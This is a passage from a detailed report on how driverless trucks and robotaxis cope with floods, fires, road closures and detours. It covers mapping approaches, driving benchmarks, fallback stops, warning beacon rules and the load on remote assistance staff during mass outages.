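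Traffic instructions are also likely to change quickly during a fire. Police may send traffic through red lights or along the wrong side of the road, and a safe direction may become unsafe within ten minutes. Waymo's trouble with officers' hand signals, which led to one of its November recalls, would matter much more in an evacuation than at an ordinary intersection.

### From city cars to highway trucks

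All the flood incidents above involved robotaxis, but flooding affects trucks differently. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 36 tonnes, and the floor of its trailer is usually more than a metre above the road, so water that would float a Waymo might barely affect it. A truck that used a robotaxi's depth limit would therefore stop at many floods it could cross. But the truck's weight can be a disadvantage if the water has washed away the ground under the pavement, because a road that holds a car may collapse under a truck.

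Flooding is harder to handle at highway speed. At 65 mph, the truck in the earlier example needs about 120 metres to stop. Even with sensors mounted three metres up, calm water at that distance reflects about 85% of the light, so the truck has to start braking when the water is hardest to judge. An unnecessary stop is also more dangerous in fast traffic than it was on Oak Street.

Reversing freed Knudsen's car twice, but it is a poor option for a truck, especially if interstate traffic has closed up behind it. A truck therefore has to avoid more of these situations.

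The response failure in San Antonio probably applies most directly to other ADSs. Any ADS can detect a hazard correctly and still keep driving if its planner has no rule for hazards it cannot measure. Standing water can also remain on a highway hours after the rain, when the sky is clear and the wind is light. The rain and wind limits in Aurora's ODD would not keep a truck away from that water, so the ADS would have to recognise it and stop.

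## Can it drive a road it was not prepared for?

A modern ADS could probably steer along most unfamiliar roads, but public evidence that a driverless truck can do so safely is hard to find. How a truck handles an unplanned detour depends largely on its design. Map-based systems drive only on roads that the developer has mapped and tested. Map-light systems rely mainly on live sensor data, so they can at least attempt a new road.

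### Map-based driving

Aurora's trucks rely on maps. Aurora's *The Atlas* (2019) describes an HD map with two layers. The first is a 3D model of buildings, vegetation and other fixed objects, which software builds from sensor data. The second contains lanes, stop signs and traffic lights, most of which Aurora's staff drew by hand at the time. The vehicle uses the first layer to locate itself and the second to prepare for turns and stops, so it can slow down for a stop sign hidden behind a parked van.

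Aurora's map is divided into pieces about the size of a city block. Aurora can replace one piece without redoing the rest, so a road already on the map is easy to update. On an unmapped road, the truck would have nothing to match its sensor data against and would have no record of a hidden stop sign.

A map-based truck on the detour through Atlantic would get no farther than exit 60 if the developer had not approved the local roads, even if the truck could handle all nine traffic signals.

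### Map-light driving

A map-light ADS takes its turns from an ordinary navigation map and detects lanes, signs and signals as it drives. A conventional ADS has separate modules for detecting objects, predicting how they will move and planning a path. Many research systems also replace these modules with a single neural network, trained end to end, that turns camera images into a path. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WOD-E2E* that end-to-end systems are easier to scale, partly because people have less data to label, while modular systems are easier to interpret and debug.

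A map-light truck could leave at exit 60 and drive into Atlantic much as it would drive any other road, though it would still need a navigation map made for trucks. It might also keep going when it reached something it could not handle, because it would not be limited to a list of approved roads. It is therefore more likely than a map-based truck to complete the trip, but also more likely to drive unsafely. But the map-based truck is not always safer, since it may have to stop in a dangerous place.

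In practice, the designs overlap. Aurora trains its planner on the behavior of expert drivers but adds fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. These rules should make a truck more predictable on an unfamiliar road, but they need exceptions for when police are directing traffic.

### When the lane lines have moved

Aurora's trucks can depart from the stored map when a crew has repainted the lane lines to lead traffic around roadworks. Aurora's *Eyes on the road(map)* (2022) explains that the perception system detects that the new lines don't match the map, and the truck then follows them instead of the stored path. Before Aurora released this capability, the truck relied on its human operator in such places.

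A detour is a much bigger departure than shifted lane lines. When the lines have moved by a few metres, the truck is still on an approved interstate, and most of the map, such as the position of the next exit, is still correct. An unmapped county road has no stored path to return to. The 2022 release also depended on having new lines to follow, and Aurora was still working on lanes marked by temporary barriers.

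Aurora took another two and a half years to start driving without an operator. In 2022 it had expected to complete its safety case by the end of 2023, but its driverless service began in spring 2025. Aurora spent much of that time on other abilities, but the delay shows that a company can take years to trust a working feature with nobody in the cab.

### A map from one drive

Aurora (2026) announced in February that it could build most of a new map after a person drives the road once. Software in the cloud then generates, with "little to no human assistance", the lanes, signs and other features that staff used to draw. If this works as described, Aurora could collect the data for the 18-mile detour through Atlantic in under an hour. The announcement doesn't give an error rate for these maps.

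A detour can be mapped without the truck ever having been tested on it. The map can show that the detour turns right onto Poplar Street, but not whether the truck makes that turn without its trailer climbing the curb, or whether it finds a gap for the left turn onto Iowa 83. A mapping drive also records the road on an ordinary day, without the long queues, temporary signs and people directing traffic that a closure brings.

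Aurora treats mapping and testing as separate jobs. It ran more than four million tests before clearing the software release that came with the new mapping method. Its earlier releases had expanded the service first to Dallas–Houston, then to night driving, and then to El Paso. It began delivering to new customer sites, including a sand mine at Monahans, Texas, with people supervising.

This is some of the best evidence on how a deployed freight system enters new areas. Mapping has become much faster, but Aurora still did not send a truck to a new site unsupervised based on a map alone. A sudden detour leaves even less time, because someone has to map the road before the truck reaches it.

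### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

A map-light truck needs some way to tell when a road is too different from those it learned on. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, developed a method that detects some shifts by measuring how much several neural networks disagree. It works as follows:

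1. Train *K* networks to imitate an expert driver, each on a slightly different sample of the same data.
2. In a new scene *x*, have each network *k* score every possible plan *y* by how likely an expert would be to drive it. The score is the logarithm of that likelihood, log *q*<sub>*k*</sub>(*y* | *x*).
3. Measure the disagreement about a plan by the variance of its scores: *u*(*y*) = Var<sub>*k*</sub>[log *q*<sub>*k*</sub>(*y* | *x*)].
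4. Find each plan's worst score and choose the plan whose worst score is highest: *y*\* = arg max<sub>*y*</sub> min<sub>*k*</sub> log *q*<sub>*k*</sub>(*y* | *x*).

The networks score plans similarly in familiar scenes, because they learned from many examples like them, but tend to extrapolate differently in unfamiliar ones. When the car has a destination, the method adds a term that favours plans leading towards it.

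Suppose three networks score three plans at a junction partly blocked by cones. The numbers are invented, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Turn left | −8 | −2 | −9 | −6.3 | −9 | 9.6 |
| Slow down and follow the car ahead | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

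Two of the networks strongly favour going straight on, so that plan has the best average score. But the third scores it very badly, perhaps because it alone gives enough weight to the cones. The worst-score rule therefore selects the plan to slow down and follow the car ahead.

Filos and colleagues tested the method on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from a software autopilot in one simulated town, then drove in places with features that town lacked, such as hills and roundabouts. A trip succeeded only if the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation. The table shows the average and worst scores for a single network and for two ways of combining several.

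| Task | Single network | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Busy town | 47.1% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

Combining the networks helped on every task, but even the best version failed on most roundabout trips. The single-network method had previously succeeded on almost every trip in a standard test that trained it in one simulated town and had it drive in another. Doing well in a new town is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle a road layout it has never encountered.

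Completing more trips also did not always mean fewer violations. On roundabouts, another method completed only 8% of its trips but committed slightly fewer violations per kilometre than the worst-score planner, although the difference was within the margin of error.

The researchers also checked whether disagreement could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. Disagreement among the networks was a useful warning, but the single network's own confidence was not. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 116 metres in four seconds, slightly less than the 120 metres the loaded truck in the earlier example needed to stop, so a highway truck would need the warning sooner.

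In another version of the method, the system signals a human driver to take over when the variance passes a threshold, then learns from the driver's actions. Success rates on the hardest tasks rose with more of these demonstrations, though learning new roads this way can make a network worse at old ones. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to take over, and a remote specialist who only gives advice could not demonstrate the driving.

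The main weakness is that networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the road is safe. If none of them was trained on examples of deep floodwater, they may all score it as wet pavement, and the car would drive on. Strong disagreement between them is still a good reason to slow down.

### Rare events in recorded driving

Waymo's open dataset of rare driving situations, WOD-E2E, is one of the most relevant tests of newer systems. Its 4,021 clips from real drives include construction closures that change the route, people in uniform directing traffic, emergency vehicles blocking the road, floods and roadside fires. To estimate how rare such situations are, Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving. Software flagged 0.1% of those miles as unusual, and human reviewers kept about a third of the flagged miles.

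For each clip, trained raters choose three possible paths for the next five seconds and score them from 0 to 10. They take off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model plans its own path from the camera images. If its path is close to one the raters scored, it gets that score. Otherwise, the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

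Six models with detailed reports scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The best, Poutine, uses a language model to reason about the scene before it outputs a path. Its developers also rewarded it for high rater scores during training, so part of its lead may come from learning how the test is scored.

These scores are less impressive than they seem, because the scale effectively starts at 4. A model that earned a perfect 10 on two-thirds of the clips and went completely wrong on the rest would average 8.0, about the same as Poutine. A model that drove fairly well on every clip would get about the same average, but a freight operator would much prefer it.

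The test is also easier than a real detour. The model gets a command to go left, right or straight on, so it doesn't have to work out the route from detour signs. The researchers derived these commands from where the vehicle went. At 25 mph or more, a path can be up to 1.8 metres to the side of a rated one after five seconds and still get the full score. A truck centred in an ordinary freeway lane has only about half a metre to spare on each side.

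Most importantly, none of the models drove a vehicle in this test. As in the work-zone studies, each only planned a path for a recorded scene, so an early steering error had no consequences.

### New cities and simulated roads

Other researchers train a model in one city and test it in another. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end model trained only on recordings from Boston. Its average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The share of planned paths that would have led to a collision rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%.

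Singapore drives on the left, so the switch to Singapore is a harsher change than leaving an interstate for a road in the same state. Letting the model adapt to the new scenes during the drive, as it would need to on a detour, recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy.

Some methods prepare a model for a particular city in advance. *CityGen* (2026) generates synthetic training images in the style of another city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a model trained for Singapore gets further training in simulation for Boston and Pittsburgh, without recordings of local drivers to copy. It then drives there much better than a model without this extra training. Such preparation could make it cheaper to add a new city or a likely detour, but it would not help a truck already approaching a closed exit.

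*RoCA* (2025) is closer to the detour problem. It adds a module to an end-to-end model during training and finds that the model performs better in an unfamiliar city, even before any adaptation to it. Like the SparseDrive tests, the RoCA tests used recorded scenes.

In simulation, the model's own steering does affect what happens next. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes to measure the effect of an unfamiliar event. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one adds something absent from the training scenarios. The additions include crossing animals and a fully blocked road where the car has to stop, according to *BLUE* (2026), which also uses the test. Success rates for several leading models fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes.

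These test routes average only 219 metres, and a real detour has many difficult places. If the detour through Atlantic had 15 places as demanding as a test route, an ADS that handled each correctly 95% of the time would get through all of them on only 46% of trips. At 99%, it would get through all of them on 86% of trips. These figures assume that failures are independent.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports much worse results in simulation. The researchers trained several systems in one simulated town and tested them in four others. The three main systems had average success rates of 5.8% to 14.3%, and a town with a large highway was among the hardest. The DriveVLM-RL system had the lowest success rate but was arguably the safest of the three, because its collisions averaged 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two.

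These low rates are probably due more to training in a single town than to the limits of driving models in general. A commercial developer has data from far more places.

### Models that reason in language

A model that can reason in words might do better on a detour, because it could connect an "I-80 detour" sign with the turn it has to make next. Nvidia's Alpamayo is built to reason this way. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how one part of the model writes out its reasoning and another part then generates the path. Engineers can read the reasoning afterwards, which may help them understand why the model took a wrong turn.

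The same study identifies both parts as causes of delay. At 65 mph, a truck travels 29 metres for every extra second the model takes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that the developers tested the model in simulation and on a vehicle. That is more testing than for models that have only planned paths for recorded clips, but it is still a long way from a driverless service.

It is not yet clear how much the reasoning helps. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning allows language-based models to learn more from other driving datasets. But one such model, HMVLM, was trained only on the WOD-E2E clips and scored 7.74, while AutoVLA used two additional datasets and scored 7.56. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is not conclusive. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the results of language-based models vary more than those of models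 without language.

### Would a general model solve the detour problem?

Supporters of general models argue that a system able to drive well anywhere would handle a detour like any other drive. Nobody can map and test every road that police might choose, and human truck drivers manage unfamiliar roads without such preparation. The models are also improving quickly, so low scores from 2025 may be a poor guide to what is possible now.

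Tesla offers the most extensive real-world support for this view. Its driver-assistance system works on ordinary roads across the United States without the company first validating each one. But a human driver can correct its mistakes, and Paxton argues that having a person there to take liability makes the system easier to deploy in cars. Tesla's experience therefore shows that the system can drive on a wide range of roads, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a truck with no one in it.

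The main objection is that average scores can hide rare but serious failures, because most driving is so predictable that a model can score well without detecting the road. AD-MLP, a simple model that plans from the car's own motion and uses no camera images, is an extreme example. *RoCA* lists its average path error on a standard set of recorded scenes as 0.66 metres, the same as for PARA-Drive, which does use cameras. On a harder subset, 1.40% of AD-MLP's planned paths led to a collision, compared with 0.24% for PARA-Drive.

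The objection applies to mapped roads too, because restricting a vehicle to known roads does not prevent rare failures when those roads change. Waymo's cars had detailed maps of the freeways where they entered construction zones. They must have driven past many other closures correctly, but California still judged them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

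The case for general models is stronger on a slow detour than on the highway. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a loaded truck at 25 mph can stop in about 21 metres, so it has much more room to correct a mistake. A developer could reasonably let a general model drive through Atlantic in a slow queue well before trusting it on an unfamiliar interstate. But the rural parts of that detour are faster, and driving slowly doesn't help if the truck has turned towards a bridge it can't fit under.

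## What happens when the vehicle cannot go on?

A driverless truck that cannot continue should slow down, leave the traffic lanes and wait for help. This can work well on an open highway with a wide shoulder. But during a closure, flood or fire, there may be no safe place to stop, and the people who could help may be far away or busy with other trucks.

### Aurora's fallback, step by step

The minimal risk condition is the stopped state, and the minimal risk maneuver is the driving that gets the truck there. In Aurora's safety report, the maneuver works roughly like this:

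1. The truck detects a fault or a condition outside its ODD. Its software continuously checks the health of its parts, and other triggers respond to conditions such as poor visibility.
2. The software works out how serious the problem is and whether the rest of the system is healthy. Engineers have decided in advance how the truck should respond to each kind of fault.
3. The truck slows down if it needs to, and the trigger may also bring in a remote assistance specialist to review the situation.
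4. If the truck has to stop, it tries to reach a "preferred pullover", a spot that Aurora has designated on a frontage road just off the highway. If it can't get there, it uses the shoulder.
5. If a fault clears up on the way, the truck continues its trip. If the fault clears up after the truck has stopped, a specialist has to approve its return to the route.

The truck has backup steering, brakes, power, computing and communications, so a single failure should not prevent it from finishing the maneuver.

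A frontage road is a much better place to stop than the shoulder because fast traffic does not pass right beside the truck and a repair crew can reach it easily. But the truck has to keep driving to get there. If the next exit is six miles away and the truck can only go 30 mph, the drive takes 12 minutes, and a truck with a badly damaged tire may not make it. Frontage roads run beside much of the interstate in Texas but are less common in the deserts of New Mexico and Arizona.

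A closure can also make the preferred stopping spot unusable, either because the spot lies beyond the blockage or because the detour runs past it. During the August closure at Vinton, deputies sent all westbound I-10 traffic along the frontage road, where a parked truck could have held up the whole detour.

### Stopping in time

A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, the total is

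*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 65 mph, *v* is about 29 metres per second. The table uses 2.5 seconds as a cautious reaction time for a human driver and half a second for an ADS.

| Vehicle | Reaction time | Deceleration | Stopping distance from 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a human driver | 2.5 s | 8 m/s² | 125 m |
| Loaded truck with a human driver | 2.5 s | 4 m/s² | 178 m |
| Loaded truck with an ADS, braking hard | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 120 m |
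| Loaded truck with an ADS, braking gently | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 226 m |

An ADS that reacts this quickly can stop a loaded truck in about the same distance as a person needs to stop a car.

Aurora's long-range lidar detects objects more than 450 metres away. Even with the cautious estimate of 178 metres for stopping, the truck has about 270 metres to spare, or a little over nine seconds at 65 mph. It can use that time to check the object again, change lanes or brake gently, which matters because the driver behind may be following too closely. Aurora says conventional lidar detects objects nearly nine seconds later at highway speeds. At 65 mph, this implies a range of about 190 metres, which leaves almost no margin.

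The extra range helps only if the truck has a clear line of sight. The usual US design standard for a 65 mph road guarantees a view of about 197 metres (645 feet), so a stopped queue beyond a crest or bend may not be visible until the truck is that close. The truck could still stop by braking hard, but it would not have room to brake gently.

### When there is nowhere good to stop

The calculation covers only what is ahead of the truck. A truck that stops in time to avoid a crash may still cause another if it stays in its lane. It needs a shoulder to get out of the way, and even a full-width shoulder leaves little room. A typical interstate shoulder is 10 feet wide and a trailer is 8.5 feet wide, which leaves at most 1.5 feet between the trailer and the lane.

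Many bridges and work zones have a narrow shoulder or none, so if the truck still steers and brakes properly, it may be safer to keep going slowly with its flashers on. At 20 mph, it would cross a mile-long bridge in three minutes, but if it stopped there, it might block a lane for an hour. Stopping would be the worse option here, yet an ADS that always stops as soon as it detects a serious problem would do so. No simple rule covers every case, because driving on could be more dangerous than stopping if the brakes are failing or the sensors are blocked.

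In a fire or flood, a stopping place that is safe when the truck arrives may be dangerous half an hour later. A grass fire that advances at 5 mph covers a mile in 12 minutes. A flood can wash out the ground beneath a parked truck or cut off the road a recovery crew would use. The truck therefore has to keep checking its surroundings after it stops, and must be able to leave.

A stopped truck may not be able to leave easily. Even after the fault that stopped it has cleared, it needs a specialist's approval to return to its route, which requires a working connection and a specialist who is free. Aurora's trucks also immobilise themselves after a collision, once they have come to a complete stop. This protects police and paramedics from a truck that suddenly moves, but it could leave a lightly damaged truck stuck in the path of a fire.

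No one is aboard a driverless freight truck, so stopping in a bad place mainly endangers other people. The truck can block an evacuation route or add its fuel and cargo to a fire.

### The danger to other people

A secondary crash is one caused by an earlier incident, such as when a driver runs into a stopped truck or the queue behind it. If a highway carries 800 vehicles an hour in one direction, 600 will pass a truck that waits 45 minutes on the shoulder. If the truck is in a lane, every driver behind it in that lane has to notice that it has stopped and move over. At night, reflective tape on the trailer helps drivers see it, but they may take several seconds to realise that it isn't moving.

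The end of the queue can become more dangerous than the truck. Suppose the truck and a crash ahead of it block both lanes, 400 vehicles an hour arrive in each lane, and each vehicle takes up 12 metres. The queue then grows at about 3 mph, so after half an hour it ends a mile and a half back, where arriving drivers can't see any warning lights on the truck.

A stopped truck can also block rescuers. When queues fill the lanes, the shoulder may be the only way for an ambulance or tow truck to reach a crash. A firefighter can ask a human driver to move up a few yards, but if the cab is empty, the firefighter has to find out who operates the truck and phone them.

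When an Aurora truck is immobilised and safe to approach, amber lights above its side mirrors flash out of step with each other. First responders can then call a toll-free number and open a lockbox containing the truck's documents. However, Aurora's trucks also use flashing amber lights to warn approaching traffic, so responders have to know what each pattern means, and a deputy in a rural county who has never encountered a driverless truck may well not.

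### Warning triangles and flashing beacons

A stopped truck with an empty cab cannot follow the warning-device rule of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck-safety regulator. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026), the driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (burning flares). On a divided highway, the devices normally go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. An approaching driver at 65 mph covers 200 feet in about two seconds, so the farthest triangle gives a modest but useful warning.

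Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, but FMCSA (2024) refused in December 2024. FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reports that the agency found little data on how such a broad exemption would affect safety. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), had objected that the lights had no proper backup if they failed.

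The government changed course within a year. On October 9, 2025, the Department of Transportation gave Aurora permission to use the beacons, according to Aurora's *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025). This first permission was a three-month waiver, and more followed. The January version, FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), set these conditions:

- The cab needs amber lights facing forward and backward, at least 100 inches above the ground, with redundant power sources.
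- The lights must come on as soon as possible, and within ten minutes at most, whenever the truck stops on the road or shoulder for anything other than a normal traffic stop.
- They must keep flashing until the truck moves again or someone recovers it.
- The truck may not carry hazardous materials.
- It must run mainly on interstates, and may use other roads only when necessary and only if they belong to its validated ODD.
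- The company must report any crash that happens while the beacons are on, or should have been on, within five days.

The redundant power addresses Spencer's main objection. Under the condition about roads, the waiver would not have covered a truck that broke down while detouring on a county road its developer had never validated.

In October 2026, FMCSA replaced these short waivers with a five-year exemption for qualifying driverless trucks (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). PolicyRisk's *Trucks Get Green Light for Flashing Amber Brake Lights* gives October 7 as the start date and 2026-20734 as the government notice number. The exemption covers Aurora and similar companies. Aurora had proposed terms much like the waivers', but also asked to run tank trucks and double or triple trailers. The decision removes the legal side of what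 Paxton considered a major obstacle to Aurora's expansion.

The beacons have some advantages over triangles. A truck can turn them on the moment it stops, while a driver has ten minutes to put out triangles and has to walk beside fast traffic to do it. Aurora also points out that triangles can blow away or fall over. But a beacon cannot warn anyone who can't see the cab. If a truck stops just beyond a crest, a human driver can put a triangle ahead of the crest, where approaching drivers will see it before they see the truck.

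There is little evidence from the road. Under the first waiver, 34 Aurora trucks drove over 500,000 miles in three months and used the beacons for nearly ten hours, with no crashes while the trucks were stopped. Even a rate of one crash every three or four hours of beacon use would be statistically compatible with that result. The true rate is surely much lower, but ten hours of use is too little to estimate it.

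Most of those miles were also not driverless. Aurora's driverless total grew by only about 150,000 miles between early October and January, so trucks with an operator aboard must have covered most of the rest. Because an operator can often drive a faulty truck to a better place, the record may understate how often a truck with nobody aboard would have to stop.

Aurora also submitted two studies from 2022, one that Waymo sponsored at Virginia Tech and one that Aurora prepared itself. OOIDA considers them inadequate, according to its magazine, Land Line. The companies' interest in the result doesn't make the studies wrong, but data from thousands of real stops would be more convincing. The waivers required each company to report how often, where, why and for how long its beacons came on, and publishing those reports would help settle the matter.

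### What remote assistants can and cannot do

Aurora staffs its command center whenever its trucks are on the road. The specialists there can view a truck's sensor feeds, suggest what it should do and talk to police. Aurora lists an unusual road closure among the situations where their advice may help.

Remote assistance suits a problem like a funeral procession. Suppose a truck is waiting at a light that turns green while a line of cars with their headlights on keeps crossing against the red. The ADS may detect only a series of drivers running a red light, but a specialist can recognise the procession at a glance and advise the truck to wait for the last car. Remote assistance works well here because the truck is already stationary, a short delay does no harm, and the advice is simple.

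At highway speed, a remote specialist usually cannot respond in time to an immediate danger. A truck at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, and a person needs at least that long to open the feed and understand the scene. The truck therefore has to avoid the danger and reach a safe place by itself, and the specialist mostly helps decide what to do next.

Aurora's remote specialists can advise the truck but not steer it, so somebody has to travel to the truck if it wrongly rejects their advice. The specialists also can't set out a triangle, move a fallen cone or check whether the shoulder is soft.

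Public figures for how many trucks each Aurora specialist supports are hard to find. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. A highway truck probably needs help less often than a city taxi, so a freight company could be tempted to use even fewer staff per vehicle.

### When many trucks need help at once

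Suppose 100 trucks stop at the same moment, each needs six minutes of a specialist's time, and five specialists are on duty. They help five trucks at a time, so they need 20 rounds of six minutes, or two hours. The last five trucks wait 1 hour 54 minutes for help, and the average wait is 57 minutes. To start on every truck within ten minutes, the company would need 50 specialists.

On a normal day, five specialists would seem like plenty. They could handle 50 cases an hour, while the 100-truck fleet in the earlier example meets only four or five closures a day. Even at a long closure, a truck arrives only about every 15 minutes in each direction, so one specialist could keep up unless each truck needed help several times along the detour.

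The main danger is an event that stops many trucks at once, such as a regional storm, a failed phone network or a software fault that affects the whole fleet. Each case may also take longer, because the scenes are more confusing and police are harder to reach. If each took 12 minutes instead of six, the last truck would wait nearly four hours.

If 30 trucks have stopped for the same reason, one specialist may be able to decide for all of them. But trucks in different places may face different dangers, and a mistake in a group instruction would affect every truck that followed it.

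### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The outage affected as many as 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

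Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said the outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to delays. The delays left some cars standing at intersections and added to the congestion.

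The confirmation check is a sensible precaution when one traffic light fails, but it becomes a weakness when hundreds fail together, because the cars all send similar requests at once. If one in 20 of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request, for example, there would have been about 350 requests.

Robotaxis also blocked each other, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff might have to free one car before they could help the next. A system that handles each request separately, in the order it arrives, could waste time on a car that is still blocked by another. Human traffic officers avoid this by clearing the front of a jam first.

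The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Extra staff would not help a car that has lost its connection. The same applies to trucks on remote stretches of highway, where coverage can be poor even without an outage.

*Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions*, a FreightWaves article about trucks, reports that the power cut disrupted more than 1,500 Waymo cars and that a city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. The article gives both numbers second-hand. "Disrupted" could mean anything from a short delay to hours in the road, so the first figure does not necessarily mean that 1,500 cars were stranded. Still, overload on that scale is plausible. If 1,500 cars had all requested help at once, 70 assistants spending six minutes on each would have needed over two hours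 to help them all.

The 53-minute wait is arguably the more serious of the two. A dispatcher who can't get through to the company can't have a car moved out of a fire engine's way, even if the car is working properly. San Francisco's fire department complained that its crews were becoming "default roadside assistance" for stalled driverless vehicles. A company could reduce this risk by giving emergency services a separate line, staffed by people who don't also handle requests from the cars.

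As the blackout continued, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also announced a software update to help the cars cross dark intersections more decisively, and promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. The update should reduce the number of requests, but it also leaves more decisions at difficult intersections to the car's software.

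Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that after a failure like this, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would damage roads as well as knock out traffic signals and phone networks, and fire crews would have far less time to deal with stalled cars. During the flooding in November 2026, one passenger stuck in a car could no longer reach support, which gave some reason to doubt that Waymo had solved its capacity problems. But that passenger may have been calling a different team from the one that advises the cars.

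### Getting the truck moving again

How a stranded truck gets going again depends on why it stopped. The table shows the likely arrangements for a driverless freight truck with an ordinary cab.

| Reason for stopping | Who has to act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A storm has passed or the road has reopened | Remote specialist | Approves the truck's return to its route |
| A sensor or computer has failed | Technician or licensed truck driver | Repairs the fault, or drives the truck by hand |
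| A tire has blown | Company employee or tire service | Changes the tire and inspects the truck |
| The truck has crashed or cannot move | Police and a heavy tow truck | Clear the road; another tractor may take the trailer |
| The only way on is an unapproved detour | Licensed truck driver | Drives the detour by hand, or the truck waits |

After a crash or similar incident, Aurora puts one person in charge of the response and sends a team to the scene. FreightWaves describes a hypothetical 2 a.m. breakdown in which Aurora sends a support vehicle from its nearest terminal and the truck waits 45 minutes. At 65 mph, a crew can travel about 49 miles in that time, so Aurora would need six staffed bases between the terminals to reach every point on the 600-mile Fort Worth–El Paso route as quickly. With crews only at the two terminals, a truck that broke down halfway would wait more than four and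 a half hours.

The operator could instead hire local towing and tire companies, as ordinary freight companies do. Human drivers also wait hours for a repair, so a driverless truck isn't necessarily off the road longer. But a human driver can meet the repair crew, explain what went wrong and sometimes fix a small problem without them. Local crews would also need to learn how to tell whether a driverless truck is safe to work on.

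A closure makes recovery harder because the crew may get stuck in the same queue as the truck. Police might let a tow truck drive up the shoulder to clear a crash, but they have less reason to let through a relief driver who is only there to drive a working truck around a detour. If several trucks are waiting, the operator needs several drivers or has to move the trucks one at a time.

For many closures, sending a driver would not be worth it. If the road is due to reopen in four hours and the nearest driver is four and a half hours away, the truck will be moving again before the driver arrives. The operator's best choice is to leave the truck where it is, provided it stopped somewhere safe.

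## How far can planning ahead avoid the problem?

An operator can avoid many disruptions by holding trucks in the yard, choosing another highway or preparing likely detours. This works well for forecast storms and scheduled roadworks, but much less well for crashes. On a long route, most closures a truck meets will have begun after it set out.

This approach suits freight better than taxi service, because a load can often leave three hours late, while a robotaxi passenger usually wants to go now. An operator whose trucks never reach exit 60 during a closure also doesn't need to train them to drive the detour through Atlantic.

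### Waiting for better weather

Aurora has relied heavily on scheduling trips to avoid bad weather. In 2023, when its trucks still carried operators, it worked with customers to plan around storms and schedule hauls for clear conditions. When its driverless service launched, the trucks did not yet drive in rain, although their operational design domain included light to medium rain, according to Tomorrow's World Today. Aurora hoped to validate driving in rain by the end of 2025, but Trucking Dive reports that this was delayed until a software release in January 2026.

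By February 2026, Aurora had validated driverless driving in rain, fog and heavy wind. It also disclosed that bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025, a large share for a state with little snow. "Constrained" may include late or shortened trips as well as cancelled ones, and Aurora doesn't give separate figures.

Weather limits are a bigger problem on long routes. Urmson told Tomorrow's World Today that a company needs to drive in rain to support long trips "because it's raining somewhere". If a route crossed four areas, each dry 85% of the time and with independent weather, all four would be dry only 52% of the time. Neighbouring areas tend to be dry together, so the true figure would be higher, but each area also has to stay dry until the truck has passed.

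Wider weather limits let trucks drive in heavy rain, which makes them more likely to be on the road when a flood or crash closes the highway. Forecasts can also fail, as when Atlanta flooded before Waymo's weather-based flood controls took effect.

### Finding out about closures

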